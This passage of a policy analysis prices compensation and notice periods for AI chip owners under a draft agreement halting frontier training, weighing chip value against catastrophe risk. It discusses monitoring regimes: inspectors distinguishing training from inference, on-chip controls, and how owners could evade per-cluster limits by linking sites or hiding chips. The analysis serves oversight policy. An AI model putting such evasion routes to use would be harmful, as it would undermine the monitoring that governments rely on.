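The last row replaces the short-term rents of the first three years with SemiAnalysis's one-year contract prices for the second half of each year. The owner then earns about $15,800, $10,700 and $8,300 in those years, before the rise to $12,000. An owner who signed such a contract just before rents recovered would earn less in the first year and more later, so notice covers less. Owners of identical chips can therefore have quite different covered shares, depending on how they rented out the chips.

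On this evidence, six years is a better estimate than three for the H100. The range of three to five years describes fairly well how long a chip takes to earn most of its profit. Zeoli's chip has earned 64% of its six-year profit after three years and 88% after five. Lenders seem to rely on this, since loans secured on chips typically run for three to five years. But the H100's first buyers were unusually lucky, because they rented it out during one shortage and kept it long enough for another. Someone who bought a B200 at 158% of its original price in October 2026 could do much worse.

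### Old chips in a world without new ones

All these estimates assume that Nvidia and its competitors keep improving their chips. The draft agreement's cap on production could stop those improvements. Chips lose value mainly because better ones become available, so a halt to new chips would remove the main reason for retiring old ones. Kshirsagar's operator would then have no better use for the electricity than running its old chips.

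The H100 might then keep earning until the hardware failed. If that took nine years, at the upper end of the cloud record, the two-year-old chip would have seven years left and a remaining value of $86,700. Two years of notice would cover only 31% of that value, or 37% with discounting. The undiscounted top-up would rise from $24,000 to $60,000.

Nobody has ever halted the supply of new AI chips, but the 2026 shortage had a similar, milder effect. 정 attributes the September jump in H100 rents to companies that could not get enough Blackwell or newer Rubin chips. SemiAnalysis argues that higher rents lengthen the economic life of existing chips. Manufacturers were still shipping new chips when rents rose, so a complete halt could raise them much more.

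A ban on large training runs, by contrast, would push rents down, because frontier laboratories would need less capacity and the chips they gave up would compete for inference customers. Demand for old chips would fall too, since SemiAnalysis notes that the H100 can still be the cheapest choice for some training. If the rent fell to $1.58 an hour, a third below $2.35, and stayed there for seven years, the chip would earn the same $50,700 as in four years without an agreement. If future earnings are discounted at 8%, a smaller fall of about a quarter would leave the owner equally well off.

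Even if an agreement left a chip's value unchanged, notice would replace a smaller share of it. The $50,700 would arrive evenly over seven years, so two years' notice would cover 29% of it instead of 53%.

The two effects would also come at different times. Demand for training would drop on the day of the ban, but the shortage caused by the lack of new chips would grow over years as old chips failed and demand for inference rose. So rents could fall at first and recover later. An owner with large debts might go bankrupt before rents recovered, even though the chips would eventually have paid for themselves.

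### Leaving out the agreement's own effects

A long-standing rule in expropriation law can settle whether the owner of a destroyed chip should get $24,000 or $60,000. Property is valued as if the project behind the taking did not exist. In English law this is the *Pointe Gourde* rule, after a 1947 case about a quarry in Trinidad that the Crown took for a naval base. The base had raised demand for the quarry's stone, and the Privy Council refused to compensate the owner for that increase.

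American courts have applied a similar idea to equipment. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the government requisitioned a tugboat during the Second World War, when its own need for tugs had pushed up their price. The Supreme Court held that the owner could not collect the part of the price caused by the government's own demand.

For chips, the rule gives $24,000, because the extra years of profit would exist only under the agreement. The rule also protects owners, because if the announcement of a training ban made H100s almost unsellable, the government could not use the low price to justify paying them almost nothing.

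Consolidation is more complicated because most owners would keep their chips. An owner's loss is the chip's value without the agreement minus what it will actually earn under monitoring. Many compensation laws let the state deduct gains on property that the owner keeps, though the details vary. In the example above, an owner whose rent stayed above $1.73 for seven years would have no loss to claim at an 8% discount rate, so paying immediately for lost training income would overcompensate that owner.

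Nobody can observe the market that would have existed without the agreement. For a coal plant, the valuer can still look up the price of electricity, but after a worldwide halt to new chips, all chip rental prices would reflect the halt. The valuer would have to guess when the next generation would have arrived and how much it would have lowered the price of an H100.

Governments could limit disputes over value by fixing the valuation method before they announce anything. They could average the previous year's rents from an index of actual transactions and apply a standard yearly decline, such as the A100's 18%. If rumors of an agreement had already moved prices, they would have to use rents from an earlier period. But the shortage that had pushed up rents by late 2026 had other causes, so governments would not need to exclude the shortage's effect on those grounds. Owners bear the risk of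 a weak market, so they would be entitled to the higher rents.

### Choosing a measure of value

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that people who disagree about chips are measuring value in different ways. Burry thinks companies write chips off too slowly, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that software can keep old hardware productive. Both could be right, since a chip can be useful without having been a good investment. Rajgopal separates four ways to value a chip, which give very different figures for the two-year-old H100.

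| Yardstick | What it measures | Rough value |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cost | price paid, less depreciation so far | $26,700 |
| Value in use | present value of what the owner will earn with it | $43,700 |
| Exit value | what a buyer would pay today | $18,500 |
| Replacement value | cost today of buying the same computing capability | $35,000 |

The first figure assumes a six-year accounting life, and the second is Zeoli's figure for the remaining profit, discounted at 8%. The third is Cao and colleagues' March 2026 price for a used H100 without its server. Their speed measurements imply that a B200 does about 2.1 times the work of an H100 on a small language model, so matching one H100 takes about $35,000 worth of a $75,000 B200.

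Historical cost has the same weakness as Alberta's book values, and it would have badly undercompensated the owners of B200s in October 2026. Exit value comes from outside the company, but the market for used chips is thin, and specialized equipment may be worth little to anyone except its owner. Replacement value works if the owner can buy another chip, but under an agreement the owner might not be able to get one, and a new chip would face the same restriction as the old one.

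Value in use is therefore the right measure of the loss, and the covered-share calculation uses it as the remaining value. But it relies on the owner's forecasts, which Rajgopal notes tend to be optimistic. It is also hard to separate the chips' contribution to a company's profit from that of its software, data and engineers. Meta, for example, doesn't rent out computing power, so it has no separate revenue from its chips.

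The best compromise is probably to calculate value in use from market rents, assuming the same running costs and lifespan for every owner of a given model. Meta would get the income its chips could have earned on the rental market. This might be less than the chips are worth inside its advertising business, but much of the work they do there is inference, which the draft agreement would still allow. The other yardsticks can serve as checks. For example, if an owner could have sold a chip the day before the announcement for more than its calculated value, that value is probably too low.

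## Pricing the risk of leaving frontier compute running

The covered share measures what owners gain from a notice period, but not the harm their equipment does during it. For coal plants, that harm is fairly easy to price.

A coal plant with a capacity of 1,000 megawatts that runs 60% of the time generates about 5.3 million megawatt-hours a year. At 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it emits 4.7 million tonnes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne does about $190 of damage, so running the plant for an extra year costs the world roughly $900 million. At $51 a tonne, the figure the US government had used two years earlier, the cost is $240 million. If a gas plant would otherwise supply the electricity, only the difference in emissions counts, and both costs fall by a little under half.

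The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly four, but only the price per tonne is in serious dispute. An inspector can calculate how many tonnes a plant emitted from the fuel it burned. A second year of operation does about as much damage as the first, and ten plants do about ten times as much as one. A government can therefore compare a year's damage with a year's output, as it could for the factory machine that leaked solvent.

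For AI chips, the closest thing to tonnage is the amount of training they could do during the notice period. That amount is also easy to calculate, but nobody knows how much harm a given amount of training would cause.

### How much training fits into a year

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in just under three hours. In a year it could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

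Recent models took less compute to train than most outsiders had assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took under 10^26 FLOP to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*. The cluster could therefore complete about thirty runs of that size in a year.

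Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov points out in the same thread that "most" allows for this, and he reasons from a guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0. The year's compute would cover ten runs of that size. But Anthropic also thinks capable models can come from much smaller runs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models, and since June the company has recommended 10^25. The year's compute would cover 300 runs at that level.

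These counts assume that every chip trains models all year at its full 16-bit speed. Real training runs usually reach less than half of that speed, but 8-bit arithmetic can double it, so the two corrections roughly cancel. Many chips would run inference instead of training, which matters more. Laboratories also use a lot of computing for experiments and failed runs, so thirty runs would produce far fewer than thirty new frontier models. But an operator could use the whole year's computing to train a single model, with thirty times as much training as most of this year's Claude models.

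A cluster of this size is only 0.5% of the world's AI computing power, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at around 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably use less than half of that total. A notice period would leave all of the world's AI computing power running, including much that the leading labs don't use now but could rent.

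Some of the most worrying work may need much less compute than a full training run. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, because reinforcement learning improved the later models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, counting only full-size runs understates what can be done during a year of notice.

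### Why the second year allows more than the first

Algorithms also improve, so the same chips can do more useful training each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year.

Suppose that rate continues during the notice period and the owners keep the same chips. If the first year allows one unit of training, the second allows six, because each operation achieves six times as much. Two years therefore allow seven times as much training as one year, adjusted for efficiency. In general, if efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, T years allow this much training, measured in first years:

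(a^T − 1) / (a − 1)

For two years, the formula simplifies to a + 1. The next table compares this with the covered share for the earlier example's chip, which had four years left and level profit.

| Notice period | Covered share | Training, no progress | Training, 3× a year | Training, 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 9% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 year | 28% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 54% | 2 | 4 | 7 |
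| 3 years | 78% | 3 | 13 | 43 |
| 4 years | 100% | 4 | 40 | 259 |

Extending the notice period from one year to two roughly doubles the covered share and multiplies the training by seven. The third year adds 24 percentage points to the covered share and 36 times as much training as the first year did.

The sixfold rate is a rough estimate. Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale, then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra computing adds. Two of the families imply gains of four- or fivefold a year, but the third implies twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold, based on a 2024 study.

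The rate may also be changing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Its data don't separate better algorithms from larger runs, and Radar Digital reports that measures of capability have not sped up nearly as much. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

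On Ho and colleagues' scale, capability rises with the logarithm of training, so seven times as much training makes the best model less than seven times as capable. If the largest run stays the same size, better algorithms add about 0.3 points each year, and the gain over two years is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It is not known whether danger grows in proportion to the amount of training or to the capability score, and the answer greatly affects how long a notice period could safely be.

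### Progress that outlasts the deadline

A coal plant stops emitting when it closes, but algorithms discovered during a notice period would remain usable afterwards and weaken the draft agreement's limits. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency improves threefold a year and conclude that the size of cluster that inspectors have to monitor would shrink by the same factor. After two years of notice, the limit would need to fall from 16 H100s to about two to give the same protection. At the sixfold rate, it would fall below one chip, so the government would have to find, move and perhaps pay for individual chips.

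This calculation may overstate the risk from small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that algorithmic improvements help large runs far more than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over ten years could be as little as twentyfold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. However, 16 H100s can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, which is a million times the compute of those small runs.

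Restricting large clusters would not necessarily stop algorithmic research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and doubted that limits on computing alone would slow such work much. The draft therefore restricts research as well. If those restrictions took effect on the day they were announced, a notice period for the chips would weaken the limits less, assuming that governments could enforce the research restrictions.

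### A break-even test

How likely would a catastrophe have to be for a year of notice to be a mistake? The answer depends on how much the notice saves and how much a catastrophe would cost:

break-even chance = saving from notice / loss from a catastrophe

Suppose the world's AI chips have a remaining value of $1 trillion. That is about $50,000 for each of the 20 million H100-equivalents estimated by Epoch AI, close to what the two-year-old H100 in the previous section would still earn. With a covered share of 28%, a year's notice preserves $280 billion of output, and it reduces the state's bill by the same amount if the state had planned to compensate owners in full. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, the break-even chance is 0.28%, or about 1 in 360. Immediate closure is cheaper if leaving the chips running for the year adds more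 than that to the chance of a catastrophe.

All of these inputs are illustrative. The table changes them one at a time.

| Changed input | Saving | Possible loss | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $280 billion | $100 trillion | 0.28% |
| Owners keep two-thirds of their income under monitoring | $93 billion | $100 trillion | 0.09% |
| Profit falls 26% a year, so notice covers 40% | $400 billion | $100 trillion | 0.40% |
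| The output is worth three times the owners' profit | $840 billion | $100 trillion | 0.84% |
| Closure would remove only half of the added risk | $280 billion | $100 trillion | 0.56% |
| Smaller catastrophe | $280 billion | $10 trillion | 2.8% |
| Everyone dies, at $1 million a life | $280 billion | $8,000 trillion | 0.0035% |

The break-even chance depends much more on the size of the catastrophe than on the value of the chips. Any plausible change to the saving moves it by a factor of about three, while changing the size of the catastrophe moves it by a factor of 800. The last row uses a low value for a life (American regulators use more than $10 million) and doesn't count anyone who would have been born later.

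The second row is probably the fairest version for consolidation, because owners would keep their income from inference. A notice period would then protect only their income from training, which is the activity that creates the danger.

### How long the notice should be

Comparing only a full year's notice with immediate closure can miss a shorter notice period that is better than both. If the danger grows with the efficiency-adjusted amount of training, it is lowest at the start, and the best deadline is when the expected harm from running another day equals the value of that day's output.

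The fleet in the example earns about $292 billion a year. Suppose the first year of notice adds a 0.1% chance of the $100 trillion loss. With sixfold progress, that chance starts at a rate of about 0.036% a year, an expected loss of $36 billion a year, and then rises steeply. The best notice period, with a discount rate of 8%, is:

ln(292 / 36) / (ln 6 + 0.08) = 1.1 years

| Chance of catastrophe added by the first year | Best notice period |
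|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 0.28% | 7 months |
| 0.1% | 13 months |
| 0.01% | 28 months |
| 0.001% | 43 months |

Once the risk is low enough to justify any notice, making it ten times smaller lengthens the best notice period by only about 15 months. Two governments whose risk estimates differ by a factor of ten could therefore still settle on deadlines fairly close together. Without algorithmic progress, a steady risk of 0.1% a year would justify leaving the chips on for all four years, because the expected loss of $100 billion a year would never exceed the value of their output.

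The result depends on the assumption that danger rises in proportion to training. If danger follows the capability score instead, it may rise slowly. If there is a threshold that some model will cross, a year could be almost harmless or carry nearly all the risk, depending on where the threshold lies.

### Why nobody can measure the probability

The most widely quoted risk estimates cover AI development as a whole. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. They also cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes badly wrong on the scale of human civilization.

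The break-even test depends on how much shutting down the chips now instead of next year would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10% and the loss at $100 trillion should prefer immediate closure if there is more than a 2.8% chance that the year's training makes the difference between disaster and safety. If the overall risk is 1%, that threshold rises to 28%. The surveys don't measure the chance that one year's training makes the difference.

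No catastrophe of this kind has happened, so its rate can't be calculated from past cases. The alternative is to watch for warning signs in the models, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that nobody knows what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or how to tell whether a model could set off dangerous AI development on its own. He expects that the point of no return won't be visible, so governments might recognize it only after passing it.

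Better measurement would help. However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI testing organization METR, finds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Lewis's more basic objection, in *General capability* (2026), is that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which always represents the same increase, so forecasters can't tell from a smooth line on a chart how close a model is to being dangerous.

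Even unusual access to a laboratory doesn't settle how much AI is speeding up its research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators confidential evidence on this question, but much of it had several plausible readings, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained quite uncertain how to interpret it as a whole. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A government would have to decide with less information unless it could demand the same access.

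Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A sharp rise in the amount of research AI systems perform would be a good reason to shorten a notice period. But no formula converts such a rise into a probability of catastrophe, and experts can't reliably distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one of 0.03%. In the base case, a government would shut down the chips if it believed the risk was 0.3% but wait if it believed the risk was 0.03%.

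The test is more useful for checking whether a position is consistent than for finding the right deadline. A government that gives a year's notice on a trillion-dollar fleet is acting as if the added risk is below about 1 in 360, or below 1 in 1,000 if owners keep most of their income. It should be prepared to explain why it believes that.

### A trained model is hard to withdraw

Barnett thinks it would be almost impossible to withdraw a dangerous model once it has been trained. He defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly to include models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, substantially help build another model that does, or be modified to do either.

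Training such a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips could run it. The finished model is a file. The largest openly available models take up around a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and training saves many copies on many different chips. Even a developer that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival government. The problem would be worse if the developer had published the file or a thief had taken it.

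Coal plants and AI chips can both do lasting harm, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and moving chips into monitored facilities does not remove a model they have already trained. But a coal plant's last year before a deadline adds only a small, roughly predictable amount of carbon dioxide to a much larger total, while the last year of frontier training could produce the one model that is dangerous.

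Chip owners themselves could lose if someone trained a dangerous model during the notice period. The draft lets them keep selling inference on the premise that existing models are safe to run. If a dangerous model existed, Barnett argues, governments would have to monitor inference too and bring even small clusters under control.

Suppose training provides a third of the trillion-dollar fleet's value and inference the rest. A year's notice saves owners $93 billion of training income. But if the year ends with a model so dangerous that governments shut down inference as well, owners lose another $480 billion. A 19% chance of that shutdown would cancel the saving, even if no catastrophe followed. The break-even chance is probably higher, because monitoring inference would cost much less than shutting it down. Even so, a long notice period doesn't necessarily benefit owners.

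An immediate halt is easier to undo. If governments stopped large training runs and decided six months later that they had been wrong, owners would have lost about 14% of their chips' training income, or $48 billion in this example, but they could switch the chips back to training the next day. Governments might be slow to admit the mistake, though, particularly under an agreement that its designers expect to last for decades.

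Irreversibility is a good reason to act before the danger is certain, but it is not evidence that the danger is near. Barnett's recommendations are cheaper than a halt. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring technology and watch what models can do. All of this could begin during a notice period.

### How dangerous the interval is

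The disagreement over stopping frontier development is about what laboratories would build next, and how soon. Even people who want to stop it mostly don't claim that current models are catastrophically dangerous. Barnett writes that they aren't, and Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them.

Larsen and colleagues want a slowdown now because they believe that companies can't yet align or control more capable models, that security is too weak, and that society isn't ready for AI that improves itself. They support even an imperfect limit on pretraining because they think the extra time is probably worth it, although they admit that laboratories would keep discovering better algorithms during the limit. Those discoveries could leak, or give a laboratory a sudden jump in capability when the limit ended. Abruptly closing frontier compute would have the same problem if research continued.

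Scher and colleagues are more worried still, but they accept some risk. They acknowledge that a country could break the agreement quickly if its chips still exist, whereas destroying the chips and the factories might force it to spend a decade rebuilding. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI is valuable and because they expect good monitoring to catch violators. A notice period involves the same kind of trade-off, with a smaller risk.

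Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, see much less danger in training itself. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI changes the world only as fast as organizations adopt it, which takes decades, and that the main risks arise when people give it power over important systems. If so, society would have time to respond to a new model, and another year of training would add little risk. They also doubt that governments can keep powerful models out of circulation, and they prefer policies that make society more resilient.

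The speed of recent progress counts against relaxed forecasts of model capabilities, but it is weaker evidence about how quickly hospitals, banks and armies will hand over control. AI research is the most serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a laboratory can adopt its own model the day it finishes training, without waiting for a cautious customer. METR has had trouble judging how much Anthropic's use of its own models already speeds up its work, which makes it hard to rely on a slow response.

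The investor Marc Andreessen claimed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down causes deaths that better AI would have prevented. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would forgo useful capabilities and hurt industry and financial markets. The break-even test adds the benefits of continued training to the saving from notice. If another year of frontier training led to medicines and other advances worth $1 trillion, the base case's break-even chance would rise from 0.28% to 1.28%. This figure should include only benefits that need new frontier models, because permitted inference would continue either way.

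The effect on rivals could matter even more. President Trump wants to preserve the American lead, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give it up. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcement elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

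Suppose another year of unrestricted training everywhere would add a 1% chance of catastrophe, and closing only American clusters would remove a fifth of that. The closure would reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points, which is below the base case's break-even chance, so giving notice would be better than closing immediately. If both countries stopped and removed four-fifths of the risk, immediate closure would be much better. If only one country closed its clusters, the risk could even increase if that gave the lead to a less careful developer.

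Another LessWrong user, replying to backslashN, argues that if frontier models need less computing than people thought, covert projects are easier and a pause can't last as long. If so, an immediate closure would achieve less, but each month of notice would also be more dangerous, because every chip still unmonitored could do more in that time.

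## Choosing a schedule by use, size and age of the chips

The break-even test treats the world's AI chips as one fleet with one closing date. Negotiators could instead set different dates according to what the chips do, how many are in one place and how much longer they will earn money. They would have to work out the costs themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track and inspect AI chips, considers whether each method would work but does not cover commercial costs.

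### Three clusters

Suppose a restriction affects three owners:

- A frontier laboratory has a new cluster of 100,000 chips with six years of economic life left. A third of its profit comes from large training runs.
- A cloud company has a four-year-old cluster of 5,000 chips with two years left. It only sells inference.
- A university has a two-year-old cluster of 64 chips with four years left. Its researchers do small training runs that the draft agreement would allow, but the chips are in an ordinary building and would have to move to a shared monitored site.

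To keep the arithmetic simple, each chip is one H100-equivalent and earns $12,000 a year until it is six years old, when it becomes worthless. The $12,000 is about what an H100 earns in its later years at 2026 contract prices. The university doesn't sell computing, so its "profit" is what it would pay to rent the same chips, minus its running costs. Moving a chip costs $2,000 and takes it offline for a month, which costs another $1,000. The discount rate is 8%.

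The remaining value is then $5.7 billion for the laboratory, $111 million for the cloud company and $2.6 million for the university. The laboratory has 98% of the total, so a government could be very generous to the other two without adding much to its bill.

The example measures risk in unmonitored chip-days. Each is one day on which one chip may legally run with nobody checking what it does. On the draft's assumptions about speed, reaching the training limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days, and a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times that limit, takes about 1.2 million. The laboratory could finish the larger run in 12 days and the cloud company in eight months, but the university would need 50 years.

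### Closing everything at once, or a year from now

The simplest design is to switch off all three clusters today and buy them, which costs the state $5.8 billion and leaves no unmonitored chip-days. The Netherlands did something similar at Hemweg, though it paid for the closure without buying the plant. According to the European Commission, the Dutch based the sum on the company's own data. Doing this for thousands of chip owners would be slow.

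A government that buys chips can recover some of its money by selling inference from them. If it could start straight away, the laboratory's chips would bring in $3.8 billion over their remaining life. But starting straight away would require monitoring that already works, and with that the government could have left the chips with the laboratory and banned only training.

If every cluster instead gets a year's notice before it has to shut down, the covered share is 20% for the laboratory, 28% for the university and 52% for the cloud company. The total top-up falls by about a fifth, to $4.6 billion. But the notice also allows the laboratory 36.5 million unmonitored chip-days, enough for 31 runs of 10^26 FLOP, and the university 23,400, or about 2% of one such run.

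A single date is therefore a poor fit for clusters of such different sizes. A year's notice is probably harmless at the university by today's standards, but far too long at the laboratory if the government fears frontier training.

### Stopping large training and leaving inference on

If the government bans large training runs on the first day and lets monitored inference continue, the laboratory loses $1.9 billion, compared with $5.7 billion in a shutdown. The example assumes the laboratory can't rent out its idle training chips for inference. If it could, its loss would be smaller still. Even if training brought in two-thirds of its profit, the loss would be $3.8 billion.

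The cloud company loses nothing if inspectors can monitor its chips where they are. If the company had to move the chips, which the draft leaves open for a cluster of this size, it would lose $15 million, or 14% of their remaining value. Moving the university's chips costs at most $192,000, about 7% of their value.

Inspectors cannot reach every cluster on the first day, so the draft's appendix puts the biggest ones first. Clusters with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents must be under monitoring on day 1, those with more than 1,000 by day 10, and those with more than 100 by day 100. All others with more than 16 follow within two years. Scher and colleagues chose this order because large clusters can break the training limit fastest and are the easiest to find.

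At the bottom of each stage, the deadline comes just before the cluster could finish one training run at the limit.

| Cluster size, H100-equivalents | Monitored by | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Chip-days before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | day 1 | 1.2 days | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | day 10 | 12 days | 10,000 |
| 100 | day 100 | 117 days | 10,000 |
| 16 | year 2 | 731 days | 11,700 |

Clusters near the top of a stage's size range get more unmonitored computing. One with 9,900 chips has until day 10 and could use 99,000 chip-days, enough for eight runs at the limit. In the example, the laboratory gets 100,000 chip-days, the cloud company 50,000 and the university 46,700. The schedule allows these three owners broadly similar amounts, though their sizes are very different.

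A formula would avoid the jumps between stages. The government could, for example, set a budget of 10,000 chip-days per cluster and divide it by the number of chips to get the deadline. The laboratory would then have to be under monitoring within two and a half hours, the cloud company within two days and the university within five months. The laboratory could meet its deadline only if inspectors were already on site, but the draft's day 1 also assumes that governments have prepared for months.

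Owners can get around a per-cluster budget by linking clusters. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, and that monitoring may therefore have to cover quite small data centers. A sensible rule would count all the chips one owner controls, wherever they are, though it would still miss separate owners who cooperate in secret.

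### The largest clusters get the least notice

A government that only wanted to save money would reverse the draft's order. It would give the laboratory the longest notice, because each day of continued training preserves $1.1 million of the laboratory's income. The cloud company gains nothing from a delay if its chips can stay where they are. The university gains about $42 a day in interest by postponing its move.

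If the laboratory got 120 days before the training ban, it would keep $130 million of training income (2% of its remaining value) and have 12 million unmonitored chip-days, enough for ten runs of 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who takes the danger of frontier training seriously would probably consider that a bad trade. Under the draft, the laboratory loses the $130 million, but continued inference is meant to keep its loss bearable.

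It is therefore very important that large data centers can stay in place. Any that have to move away from cities can do so gradually. If the laboratory had to move its cluster at once, it would lose up to $300 million on top of the lost training income, and would probably need far longer than a month to find space for 100,000 chips elsewhere.

The draft is inconsistent about the smallest clusters. Its main text gives them 120 days, like other clusters, but its appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100. The two periods can be partly reconciled, because the appendix also expects owners to have reported all their clusters by day 100. The two years may be the time authorities need to find owners who didn't report, in which case a university that reported its cluster would still have only 120 days.

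A final text should settle this, although little money is involved. Moving after two years instead of 120 days would save the university about $23,000. The extra time would help the authorities more, because they have to find small clusters and make room for them. Scher and colleagues admit that consolidation might require new data center space.

Their commentary also mentions a slower version, with ten days for clusters above 100,000 chips and another 30 for those above 10,000. It would give inspectors more time, but a cluster just over 100,000 would have a million chip-days, ten times as many as under the appendix. Any staged schedule also gives governments and owners longer to hide chips, so everybody should have to report from the first day, even if inspectors take months to visit.

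A government could also leave some small clusters alone until they wear out. The companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, from the same institute, carries another version of the draft. Its commentary says that AI chips typically last only a few years, and uses this to argue that chip sales are less worrying than sales of chipmaking machines. If every new chip goes to a monitored facility, the unmonitored ones should gradually disappear. The university's cluster would provide 93,000 chip-days before the end of its economic life, about 8% of what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs. An exemption looks reasonable if there are few such clusters and research restrictions hold back algorithmic progress, but much worse if there are tens of thousands of them or if a halt to new chips keeps the old ones valuable for nine years.

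### When inspectors cannot be sure

All of this depends on inspectors being able to tell inference from training. If they can't, the draft's provision for failed verification requires the chips to be turned off. The laboratory would then lose another $67 million of inference income every month. The cloud company would lose $5 million a month and the university $64,000.

Barnett describes switching the chips off as a last resort and mentions the less drastic step of giving inspectors full access to everything the chips are running. A laboratory might hate this, because the inspectors could include people from a rival country. Its customers might object too, and military data centers would probably refuse. But for an ordinary cloud company, full access could be much better than losing all its income.

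A shutdown could last for years. Scher and colleagues think chips would probably need either inspectors on site continuously or a shutdown until remote monitoring is ready. They cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a capable state. They hope retrofitting existing chips would take another one to two years if governments are already tracking them. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and control, for example, which other chips the AI chip can exchange data with. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

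If the chips stay off for two years, which is optimistic on these estimates, and then return to monitored inference, the laboratory loses $3.4 billion, including training income it never recovers. The university loses $1.5 million, more than half of its chips' value. The cloud company loses the full value of its chips, because they have reached the end of their economic life by the time monitoring is ready.

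Agreements should therefore say who pays for a shutdown. It is hard to see why taxpayers should cover the loss if an operator blocks the inspectors. But if the operator cooperates fully and the monitoring technology isn't good enough, the case for payment is strong, because the owner has done nothing wrong and can't end the shutdown. A promise to pay would also give governments a reason to develop the technology faster.

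Owners could also lose their chips because of their own government's behavior. Scher and colleagues say that chips in declared facilities are easier to disable if a country keeps violating the agreement. The version on the book's website uses "destroy" instead of "disable". Even a laboratory that had followed every rule could lose its whole cluster, and neither version specifies who would compensate it.

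### Paying owners to keep equipment switched off

Germany has tried paying owners for idle equipment. From October 2016 to October 2019, eight lignite units totalling 2.7 gigawatts left the electricity market in stages. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Lignite closure*, each unit had to stay on standby for four years and then close permanently. Grid operators could call on the units only in an emergency, such as extreme weather. The European Commission (2016) approved €1.6 billion for the owners, who could not sell electricity on the market while their units were on standby (ICIS, *EU gives green light to German 2.7GW lignite power reserve*, 2016).

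That is about €590,000 per megawatt, or €148,000 for each year of standby. The total per megawatt is nearly twice what Germany later agreed to pay for closing its remaining lignite plants. The yearly amount is more than twice the €68,000 per megawatt that owners got in a separate reserve, where they had to bid for contracts (Bundestag's *Kraftwerksreserven in Deutschland* (2021)).

The lignite payment was high because it replaced profits. Modern Power Systems' *Commission clears support for lignite closures in Germany* reports that it was based mainly on what the plants would have earned in four more years on the market. The plants would on average have run for longer than that, but the owners got nothing for the later years, so the payment in effect replaced four years of notice.

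The money mainly bought lower emissions. The Commission expected carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 11 to 12.5 million tonnes a year once all eight units had stopped. If each unit would otherwise have run for four more years, the price was around €32 to €36 a tonne, below the damage estimates in the previous section. In its *Letter to European Commission on German lignite reserve*, ClientEarth warned that the reduction could fall short by a million tonnes, and complained that the government had not agreed on further measures with the operators.

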